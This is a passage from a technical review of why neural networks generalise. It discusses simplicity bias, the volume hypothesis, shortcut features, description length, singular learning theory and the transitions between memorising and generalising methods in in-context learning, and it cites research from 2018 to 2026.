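At α = 1 the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues found for ordinary weights. At α = 0.9, a level 100 bits more complex is about 1,000 times as likely. In an ordinary network, each simple function is far more probable than each complex one. But there are so many complex functions that together they also get a large share of the parameter settings, so it isn't quite true that most settings give simple functions.

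Larger starting weights can also push training towards the lazy regime, so the chaotic networks may have differed in more than their bias. This is less worrying because Mingard and colleagues predicted the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks' functions, with both ordinary and chaotic weights, without modelling training. They combined the share of random networks at each level of complexity with the probability that a function wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random training examples, which is (1 − ε)^m.

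That would make sense if gradient descent arrives at each function about as often as random sampling does when both must fit the training data. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that these frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter, for two variants of gradient descent on one target function. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, never fitted the data on this task.

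### The Occam objection

Mingard and colleagues call the bias an inbuilt Occam's razor, after the maxim to prefer simpler explanations. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that this name hides a substantive assumption about the problem.

Classical learning theory contains a theorem that resembles Occam's razor. If a learner chooses from a class of models with limited ability to fit arbitrary data, its training error is probably close to its error on new data. This guarantee depends on the class rather than the simplicity of each model, so a small class of complicated models has it too. Large networks can fit even random labels, so they don't meet the theorem's condition. Newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual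 models. Whether a model is simple also depends on the language used to describe it.

A theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues use shows where the assumption enters. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. Choosing at random among the weights that fit gives an expected error ε on new data, and with probability at least 1 − δ

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ) ] / (m − 1)

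The true function fits the data, so P(U) is at least as large as that function's probability. If random weights compute the true function once in a million draws, 1,000 examples guarantee an error below 2.5% with 95% confidence. But for an average set of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, P(U) is 2^(−1000), and the bound on the error is about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Simplicity doesn't appear in the formula. A network biased towards complicated functions would have an equally good guarantee if it favoured the true function. Calling the bias an Occam's razor therefore doesn't explain why it helps. One also has to assume that the tasks people train networks on have answers that are simple in the same sense as the functions the network favours.

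Mingard and colleagues largely accept this. They attribute generalisation to the combination of the bias and structured data, and they note that no learner beats another on average over all possible targets. The objection is therefore mostly to the label and does not undermine their experiments. But it does show that a bias towards simple functions is not enough reason to expect networks to find the right algorithm.

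### The volume hypothesis

The volume of a group of weight settings is its share of all the settings that fit the training data. According to the volume hypothesis, settings that generalise well have far more volume than those that generalise badly, so gradient descent is more likely to land among them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that each region of good settings can be small, as long as there are enough such regions.

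The direct test is to draw random weights until some fit the training data, a method called Guess and Check, and then compare the result with gradient descent. The tests conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, give this history:

- Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed the hypothesis, and reported that Guess and Check generalised about as well as gradient descent.
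- Peleg and Hein (2024) found that it generalised worse, and traced the earlier result to the choice of starting weights and the way the loss was scaled. Their training sets had at most 32 examples.
- Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets and estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics. In many models, most of the volume lay at test results as good as those of well-tuned gradient descent or better.

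Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied image networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Guess and Check would take impossibly long with hundreds of examples, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It moves randomly through the weight settings, and the more often it has visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it is to visit that combination again. The correction needed to visit all combinations equally often shows how many settings produce each one. The longest run took 645 hours.

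The table gives test accuracy for the smallest of the three networks. The figure for random sampling is the most common accuracy among settings that fit all the training data.

| Training examples | Digits, random sampling | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random sampling | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
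| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Across the three networks and two datasets, gradient descent led by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 examples and by 5 to 14 points with 600. For the deeper network on digits, however, the lead grew from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume effect emerges as data grow. That fits the earlier disagreement, but the trend depends on how one measures gradient descent's lead over random sampling. On digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Extrapolating to a point where gradient descent no longer matters would be premature, especially from networks whose weights can take only two values.

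They also regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data, so generalising solutions can have a large volume only if the true function is one that random weights tend to produce.

### When gradient descent is provably needed

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a task simple enough to prove results about. The network must recover a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The true table has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. The network represents the table as a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them.

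As the network gets wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing random weights and ignoring the data. In a very wide random network, the entries of the table behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measured entries gives no information about the others. The theorem covers linear networks and networks with antisymmetric activation functions, such as tanh. Gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the table, at least in the linear two-layer case with suitable measurements, so gradient descent is provably necessary in that case.

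Greater depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, so a single pair of lists generates nearly the whole table. If the true table also has rank one, the probability that Guess and Check fails shrinks in proportion to 1/depth. The proof assumes a linear network and rescaled weights.

In small experiments, Guess and Check did worse with wider networks and better with deeper ones, as predicted. But Pakman and colleagues found nearly the opposite effect of width, as random sampling was more accurate with their wider network in five of six comparisons. Their networks used ReLU neurons, which the width theorem doesn't cover. How well random sampling generalises clearly depends on the architecture, and no general rule for this has emerged.

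### From simple functions to compact algorithms

Even a strong bias towards simple functions would not show which mechanisms networks use, because P(f) includes every weight setting that computes f, whatever the mechanism. For example, some of the networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled output 0 for every input. This function is extremely simple, but each of these networks computes it with about 2,000 random parameters that happen never to push the output above zero, rather than with a compact algorithm.

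The constant function is also simpler than almost any correct answer, so the bias alone would select it. The training data have to rule out it and every other simple wrong function. If a simple wrong function fits all the training data, the bias will favour it. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, ordinary networks most often learned a function simpler than the target.

A heuristic that is usually right is harder to eliminate than a constant function, because the network can patch it with memorised exceptions. Suppose that every bit of complexity halves a function's probability, that inputs are 20 bits long, and that the heuristic is 200 bits shorter than the general rule. Naming one exception takes about 20 bits, so the patched heuristic loses its advantage after ten exceptions. Ten exceptions turn up in about 100 training examples if the heuristic is right on 90% of inputs, and in about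 1,000 if it is right on 99%. Weight decay involves much the same trade-off, with parameter norm in place of bits.

Finally, the general rule may be one of the simple functions that random weights rarely or never produce. The perceptron is an extreme case, since no weights let it compute "exactly one of these two inputs is 1". Modular addition may be a milder one. A very wide network with random weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose average prediction, under squared error, comes from a fixed kernel. Mohamadi and colleagues' lower bound on the data that symmetric kernel methods need should therefore also apply to randomly sampling weights. For large addition tables, this bound exceeds the amount of data their large-margin solutions need, so very wide networks' preference for the general rule would have to come from training.

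## When a bias towards simplicity selects a shortcut

A preference for simple functions helps only if the simplest function that fits the data is also the right one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based only on colour is very simple and gets most pictures right, except those of polar bears. A rule based on shape is more complicated but would get nearly all of them right. Colour is a shortcut in this example, meaning a simple feature that predicts the label in the training data but not when conditions change, as in pictures taken in the Arctic.

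### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they could rank features by simplicity. A feature is simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. In a linear coordinate, one class has positive values and the other negative, so the boundary needs one piece. In a 5-slab coordinate, the classes alternate in five bands, so it needs four. In one dataset, one coordinate was linear and 49 were 5-slab, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly.

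Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network relied on by shuffling a feature's values across the test examples, which removed its information about the label. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab coordinates at once left the logits essentially unchanged, even in a version with 249 of them. Yet networks trained without the linear coordinate learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

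Shah and colleagues found the same with images made by stacking a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photo of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photos alone. Weight penalties and dropout didn't change this. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer on a simple dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later made it more rigorous in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* by defining what counts as a feature.

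In these tests the simple feature was always right, so ignoring the others did no harm until conditions changed. In another experiment, the linear coordinate carried no information on 10% of examples, so it could be right on at most 95%, while every 7-slab coordinate was always right. Networks could learn the slabs from the 40,000 training examples when the linear coordinate was absent. When it was present, they still relied entirely on it. They reached 98% to 100% accuracy on the training data, presumably by memorising the exceptions, but only about 95% on test data. Shah and colleagues had already searched for the best learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay.

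### How the cheapest description changes with more data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such choices by description length. Imagine sending the labels of a training set to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a model, then the information needed to recover the labels from the model's predictions. A label to which the model gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a coin flip costs one bit. For N examples, the expected total is

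total bits = L(p) + N · (H + excess(p))

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p. H is the randomness in the labels that no model can predict. The excess is the average number of extra bits per example caused by the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. H is the same for every model, so the best model is the one with the smallest

L(p) + N · excess(p)

The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the data. Take an invented example in which a shortcut costs 100 bits and has 0.30 excess bits per example, while a robust rule costs 1,000 bits and has 0.05. The robust rule costs 900 bits more to state but saves 0.25 bits per example, so the two are equal at

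N = (1,000 − 100) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 3,600

The shortcut gives the shorter total description when there are fewer than 3,600 examples, and the robust rule does when there are more. Marty and colleagues identify two regimes, and this is an example of the first, where more data rules out shortcuts.

In the second regime, still more data makes the learner switch away from the robust rule. Training data often come from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras, and a feature can mean different things in each. A model that identifies the environment from subtle cues can use what the feature means there to predict the training labels better than the robust rule does, but it may fail in an environment it has never seen. Suppose such a model takes 5,000 bits to describe and has only 0.01 excess bits per example. It overtakes the robust rule at 4,000 / 0.04 = 100,000 examples.

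| Training examples | Shortcut, total bits | Robust rule, total bits | Complex cues, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 5,010 |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 5,036 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,500 | 5,100 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 15,000 |

The robust rule is therefore the best choice only between 3,600 and 100,000 examples. If it took more than about 4,320 bits to describe, it would not be the best choice for any amount of data, and the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the complex cues.

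Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can therefore regularise a model, though this would be hard to use in practice without knowing where the window lies. They also suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to describe a robust rule, because the network already contains part of what the rule needs. If pretraining cut that number from 1,000 to 400, the first crossing would move from 3,600 examples to 1,200.

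### The coloured-digit experiments

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. They trained new networks for each dataset size and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature across the test images.

In the first set-up, the digit's shape always gave the right label and its colour matched the label in 75% of images. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more data relied on shape.

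In the second, the images came from two equally common environments in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone was useless. Shape predicted the label 85% of the time, because the researchers had flipped 15% of the labels. Each image also had a watermark in one column of pixels, drawn from 50 patterns in one environment and a different 50 in the other. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then work out the label from the colour. As the dataset grew, networks relied more on shape at first, then less as they began to use the watermarks.

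Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. Across these variations, the predicted and observed crossings were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues attribute this difference to the theory considering only models that use one type of feature, when a real network can combine several.

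The agreement is impressive, but the test is partly circular because of how they measured model bits. They used prequential coding, which trains a network on the first examples, counts the bits needed to encode the next ones, adds those to the training set and repeats. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the same labels with the final model gives an estimate of the bits in the model itself. If a network predicts yes-or-no labels at chance for 1,000 examples and then gets everything right, the estimate for its rule is about 1,000 bits.

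In these experiments, then, a "simple" rule is one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The results show that the speed at which networks learn each feature on its own predicts which one they use when several are available, but they don't show that networks prefer rules that are short in any other description language.

The subtraction is also only an estimate, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats it as a crude heuristic. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that its result is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, measured against the weights that the same training procedure tends to produce. Their proof needs a condition that can fail if the network underfits or memorises heavily.

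### Whether gradient descent is an optimal compressor

The theory assumes that training finds the model with the shortest total description. Trained networks do compress their data. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) encoded the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length. This is good compression, but the theory assumes optimal compression, which is a much stronger property.

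Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset suggests a gap between the two. Where the linear coordinate carries no information, each label takes one bit to encode, which averages 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits for 40,000 examples. An optimal compressor would therefore have switched to a slab coordinate unless the slab rule took at least 4,000 more bits to describe than the linear one. Shah and colleagues didn't measure this difference in description length. Six cut points would take far fewer bits to write down, but the difference between the rules could be larger if measured by how quickly a network learns them.

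The choice of measure matters just as much for a theorem by LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their task, each example has d inputs, and the label indicates whether two particular inputs differ. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label except on a small share λ of examples. They prove that if λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, a two-layer network still relies on the shortcut after enough training to have learned the real rule if the shortcut had been absent. The network gets nearly every example right when the shortcut matches the label and nearly every one wrong when it doesn't.

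Suppose d is 1,000 and λ is 0.01. Naming the one input the shortcut uses takes about 10 bits, and naming the pair the real rule uses takes about 19. The shortcut leaves 0.08 excess bits per example, so a compressor that could name the inputs directly would switch to the real rule after about 110 examples, far fewer than the network is trained on in the theorem.

The real rule's description length is very different when measured by learning speed. If the network needs n examples to learn the rule alone and guesses until then, that length is about n bits. Saving 0.08 bits per example offsets this only after about 12n examples. Marty and colleagues' version of the theory therefore also predicts that the shortcut survives past the point where the network could have learned the rule alone. Gradient descent looks much more like an optimal compressor if each rule's description length is measured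 by how hard the rule is to learn by gradient descent.

Even this version doesn't fit LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with larger λ. The network eventually learned the real rule but kept the shortcut in separate neurons, although a perfect rule makes the shortcut redundant.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested the assumption more directly by starting from networks that already solved a task exactly. Each task was to predict the next symbol in a simple artificial language, such as one whose strings are a run of a's followed by equally many b's. They continued training by gradient descent with no penalty, a penalty on absolute weights or a penalty on squared weights. In all nine runs the network moved away from the exact solution and did slightly worse on test data. For the language of a's and b's, training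 without a penalty lengthened the description of the weights from 274 bits to 5,524 while shortening the description of the training data by less than 3 bits.

An optimal compressor would never make that trade. But most of the increase probably comes from the way Abudy and colleagues encode weights as fractions, in which 1/10 takes few bits and 1,117/50,000 takes many. A tiny change to a round number can therefore add many bits without much effect on what the network does. The result is still good evidence that the usual training objectives don't keep a network at a compact solution. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) had already shown for one simple language that the exact solution isn't an optimum of these objectives. Directly minimising description length mostly preserved the exact networks or found shorter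 ones, but that objective has no usable gradient, so Abudy and colleagues had to use an evolutionary search.

The training method also affects whether a network learns the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that smaller batches reduced reliance on colour in experiments on coloured digits. Its theoretical model likewise predicts that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut and small batches favour the real feature, although it assumes that the network already has a separate part for each. The compression theory can account for this only by assigning the same rule a different complexity under each training method.

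### What this means for heuristics

A bias towards simplicity favours whatever is cheapest for the accuracy that the data make worthwhile. With few examples, that is often a heuristic. As with weight decay, the more accurate the heuristic, the more data it takes before the general rule is cheaper. Suppose the general rule is perfect and costs 900 bits more than the heuristic:

| Heuristic's accuracy | Excess bits per example | Examples before the general rule is cheaper |
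|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1,900 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 11,100 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 79,000 |

The learner can also add a second heuristic. If one heuristic is right on 90% of examples and another, which takes 50 bits to describe, corrects half its mistakes, the pair has 0.29 excess bits per example instead of 0.47. With 1,000 examples this saves about 180 bits, well over the 50 bits added. The general rule then has to take fewer bits in total than the pair, not just the first heuristic. The collection can keep growing as long as each new heuristic covers enough of the remaining exceptions. If the exceptions are all different, each new heuristic saves less than the one before, and eventually the general rule takes fewer bits in total.

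Which solution is easy to learn also depends on the network's design. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) studied a network trained to sort lists by imitating insertion sort, which moves one item at a time into place. The training signal included every intermediate step, but the network largely failed to learn them. By step 4, its internal state already contained the sorted order for 32 of 64 lists, while insertion sort never finished before step 14. Every item in this network could exchange information with every other at each step, so working out the order in parallel may have been easier to learn. Finishing early doesn't show whether the network learned a heuristic that fails on longer lists or a different compact algorithm.

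## What singular learning theory predicts about loss and complexity

In the description-length account, a model's complexity depends on the code used to describe it. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, instead measures complexity by a solution's volume in parameter space, so a solution is simple if its weights can vary a lot without affecting it.

### Many settings for one function

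If a hidden neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights also leaves the output unchanged. Statisticians call such models singular. In a regular model, every setting of the parameters gives different predictions, and every small change to the parameters has a measurable effect on them.

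The freedom matters for a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior, the probabilities before any data arrive. After n examples, it computes the new probabilities, called the posterior, by multiplying the prior probability of each setting by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

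A solution's posterior probability is the total over all the settings around it, so a solution with slightly higher loss can beat a better one if it works across a much larger region. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this total before rescaling, and the solution with the lowest free energy has the most probability. For large n,

F ≈ n · L + λ · log n

L is now the loss at the best setting in the region, and λ is the local learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ by the volume V(ε) of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks,

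V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. They illustrate it with two weights:

- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε of the best form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it stays at zero whenever either weight is zero. The area is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼.

Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first area by a factor of 10,000 but the second by a factor of only 10. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so it depends only on the number of parameters. In a singular model, λ is lower.

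The log n in the free energy comes from the same volume. After n examples, parameter settings whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n have lost most of their probability. The remaining settings occupy a volume of about (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

Unlike the parameter norm, λ stays the same when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves every output unchanged.

### When the more complex solution wins

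Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 60. The second solution's loss is lower by 0.01 per example, but its complexity term is larger by 50 log n. These differences cancel when n / log n = 5,000, or n ≈ 55,000.

| Examples | Free energy, loss 0.50 and λ = 10 | Free energy, loss 0.49 and λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,453 |
| 54,500 | 27,359 | 27,359 |
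| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,691 |

The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two solutions. The odds favour the simpler solution by more than 10^17 to 1 at 50,000 examples, and the more complex one by more than 10^21 to 1 at 60,000. The formula leaves out smaller terms, and if these differed by 10 between the two solutions, the crossover would move by about 1,100 examples.

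This comparison depends only on loss and λ, so more data favours the complex solution whether it is a general algorithm that replaces a crude heuristic or a long list of special cases that replaces a general algorithm.

### A general method that training later abandons

The second possibility occurs in transformers that learn in context, meaning that they work out a task from examples in their input without changing their weights. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, gave small transformers sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight random numbers, and

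y = t · x + noise

where the task t is a list of eight coefficients that stays the same throughout a sequence. The network has to predict each y from the pairs before it. Every training sequence was new, but its task always came from a fixed set of M tasks. M is the task diversity.

Two methods do well here. Ridge regression estimates the coefficients from the pairs in the sequence, pulling the estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise, and works on both new tasks and training tasks. A specialised method stores the M training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that better fit the pairs so far. If M is 2, a single pair will usually show which task applies, while ridge regression would have to estimate eight coefficients from one equation. The specialised method therefore has the lower loss on training tasks, but it fails on new ones.

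Researchers usually call the specialised method memorisation, but it stores tasks rather than answers to individual examples, and it works on new sequences from those tasks. By the definitions used here, it is a heuristic, though a very accurate one on the training tasks.

Carroll and colleagues trained for 150,000 steps without weight decay and measured the loss on new tasks throughout.

| Training tasks, M | Method at the end of training | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
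|---|---|---|
| 16 | Specialised | 2,570 |
| 64 | Specialised | 9,200 |
| 128 | Specialised | 14,700 |
| 256 | Between the two | 29,700 |
| 512 | Close to ridge regression | 34,400 |
| 1,024 | Close to ridge regression | 145,300 |

With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose. With 362 or more tasks, they stayed close to ridge regression. The task-diversity threshold is the point where the outcome changes from the first to the second.

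Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy, treating longer training as similar to more data. With very few tasks, the specialised method has both lower loss and lower λ, so the network learns it directly. With an intermediate number, it still has lower loss, but storing more tasks raises its λ above that of ridge regression, so the network learns ridge regression first and switches to the specialised method later. With many tasks, the two methods give similar predictions, so their losses differ little, but the specialised method has a much higher λ, so the switch would come very late.

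To check this, they estimated λ for the trained networks by sampling nearby weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. For networks that ended up specialised, λ increased with M and passed the value for ridge regression at around the task diversity at which the temporary general phase first appeared. This supports the explanation, but above 32 tasks the estimate stopped rising, although storing more tasks should raise λ. The networks may have learned only an approximation of the specialised method. Where networks stayed with ridge regression, there was no specialised network to measure.

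### Predicting the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into numerical predictions. They studied three settings, each with a generalising predictor and a memorising one:

| Setting | Generalising predictor | Memorising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next ball drawn from an urn | Uses the counts so far, plus one for each type | Compares the draws with the urns seen in training |
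| Linear regression | Ridge regression | Compares the pairs with the training tasks |
| Label a noisy copy of an item shown earlier | Copies labels from similar items in the sequence | Recalls labels from training and ignores the sequence |

They modelled a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on the memorising one is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) · log 2

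N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these by compressing each predictor's code and any data it stores, then counting the bits. Only the first term grows during training, so the simpler predictor dominates early on.

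The model has three fitted parameters. γ sets how much the loss difference counts, β sets how much complexity counts, and α allows for networks learning less from each step as training goes on. Across 72 configurations, each with 11 training runs, the model accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on linear regression. On classification the average agreement was 0.92, and on the urns the average rank correlation was 0.97. Removing any parameter made the fit worse.

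Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = [ (K_M^β − K_G^β) · log 2 / (γ · ΔL) ]^(1/(1−α))

More tasks make the memorising predictor longer and shrink its advantage in loss. Both changes delay the switch, and the exponent magnifies the delay because it is above 1. For example, suppose α is 0.5 and doubling the number of tasks raises the complexity difference by half and halves the loss difference. The quantity in brackets then triples, and the switch takes nine times as long. In the urn experiments, the time to the switch did grow faster than the number of tasks.

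This is strong evidence that loss and complexity together predict the behaviour, but weaker evidence about why. The model assumes a bias towards simplicity rather than deriving it from gradient descent. β also has to change with the network. It fell as the middle layers got wider, and wider transformers memorised more. The size of compressed code also doesn't always measure what is simple for a transformer. In three classification configurations, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

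### Why grokking runs the other way

In grokking, the general solution comes last. The two cases differ in which solution is more complex and which has the lower training loss.

| | Grokking on modular addition | In-context regression with intermediate task diversity |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | Memorised answers | General method |
| Later solution | General algorithm | Specialised method |
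| Training loss of the later solution | About the same | Lower |
| Complexity of the later solution | Lower | Higher |

In both cases the network ends with the solution that has the lower free energy. A memorising network on modular addition already has almost no training loss, so the less complex solution has the lower free energy. In the regression task, a specialised method can always reach a lower loss than the general one.

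But the free energy doesn't explain why memorisation comes first in grokking. If the losses are equal and the general solution has the lower λ, the formula favours the general solution from the start. The order must come from how quickly gradient descent learns each solution, as in Varma and colleagues' account. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that their trade-off doesn't cover transitions to a less complex solution, although the smaller terms in the free energy might account for them.

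*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation explicit, using λ to determine which solution is preferable for a fixed dataset and treating the timing as a matter of training dynamics. In two-layer networks learning addition modulo 53, the estimated λ, averaged over 100 runs, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased. The estimates used only training data.

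Their formulas are less conclusive. For this network, with 1,024 hidden neurons, they give a λ of at most 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for a typical general solution, which would make the general solution more complex. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula holds the hidden layer's weights fixed. Having many redundant neurons would also lower the general solution's λ, but it would fall below 27,136 only if fewer than about 344 neurons were distinct. The case for a simpler general solution therefore depends on the measurements.

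Cullen and colleagues also found that the final λ grew in proportion to network width, even though networks of every width generalised. So λ measures how a particular network implements a function, not how short the underlying algorithm is.

### Whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner

The free energy formula applies to Bayesian learners, which assign probability to every region of parameter space at once. Gradient descent instead follows a single path and may never reach the region with the highest probability.

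Langevin dynamics is a version of gradient descent that adds random noise of equal strength in every direction at each step. In the long run, it visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds a pull towards more singular regions that grows without limit near them. The result requires smooth functions, which excludes networks with ReLU neurons.

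In ordinary training, noise comes from picking random batches of examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that this noise is stronger in some directions than others and changes from place to place. Unlike a Bayesian learner, the network can also get stuck in a direction where the loss is flat. Making the noise very small doesn't remove the difference between the two. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that training forever and then reducing the noise to zero can lead to a different state from doing so in the reverse order.

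*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) compares the two kinds of learning directly. Its network compresses six numbers into two, giving each of the six a direction in a plane, and then reconstructs them. In one solution, five of the directions form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth number. In another, all six form a hexagon.

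| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds ½ to λ. The theory predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and sampling from the posterior showed the switch between 600 and 700.

Under stochastic gradient descent, the networks also moved from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss, and the estimated λ rose as the loss dropped. But Chen and colleagues never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by high loss, and conclude that Bayesian transitions and transitions during training are not necessarily related. Their weaker hypothesis is that every transition during training has a Bayesian counterpart, but a Bayesian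 transition need not have a counterpart in training.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to build this limit into the theory. They find that late in training, weights drift more slowly than in a random walk. They use a model of that drift to derive a modified posterior, which adjusts the probability of each region for how easily training can reach it. The derivation assumes large batches and noise that a single local strength can describe.

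The task-diversity threshold may be another departure from Bayesian learning. For any finite number of tasks, the specialised method has slightly lower loss, so a Bayesian learner would always switch to it given enough data. Carroll and colleagues found that networks trained on 362 or more tasks did not switch. They consider several explanations, including too little capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training, but reach no firm conclusion.

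Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the switch to memorising would still happen, but very slowly. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformers kept moving closer to the memorising predictor, relative to the generalising one, throughout training. This contradicts an earlier claim by Raventós and colleagues that transformers above the threshold only become more general. But the transformers were also still getting closer to the generalising predictor in absolute terms, so the eventual switch is an extrapolation.

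The switch from one predictor to the other may also never finish. With a constant learning rate, many of Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers stopped partway, although their theory predicts a complete switch. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some of them closer to the prediction, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, it helped when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak, but not when it took 5,000.

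The optimiser's settings also affect λ. When Lau and colleagues trained an image network with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum (carrying over part of each previous step), it reached solutions with lower λ and higher test accuracy. Most runs still brought the training loss close to zero. So gradient descent can favour solutions with low λ, but how strongly depends on settings that don't appear in the free energy formula.

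## Learning discrete skills in order of use

In the regression experiments above, transformers moved between two methods for a single task, but predicting text takes many abilities, such as spelling, closing brackets and recalling capital cities. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn such abilities one at a time, starting with the most used. A large network would then be a long list of separately learned skills, each of which could be a shallow heuristic or a compact algorithm.

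### From skill frequencies to a power law

The model is meant to explain scaling laws. As language models get larger or train on more data, their average loss falls smoothly along a power law, which means that each tenfold increase divides the loss by about the same factor. Individual abilities, however, often appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues reconcile the two with three hypotheses:

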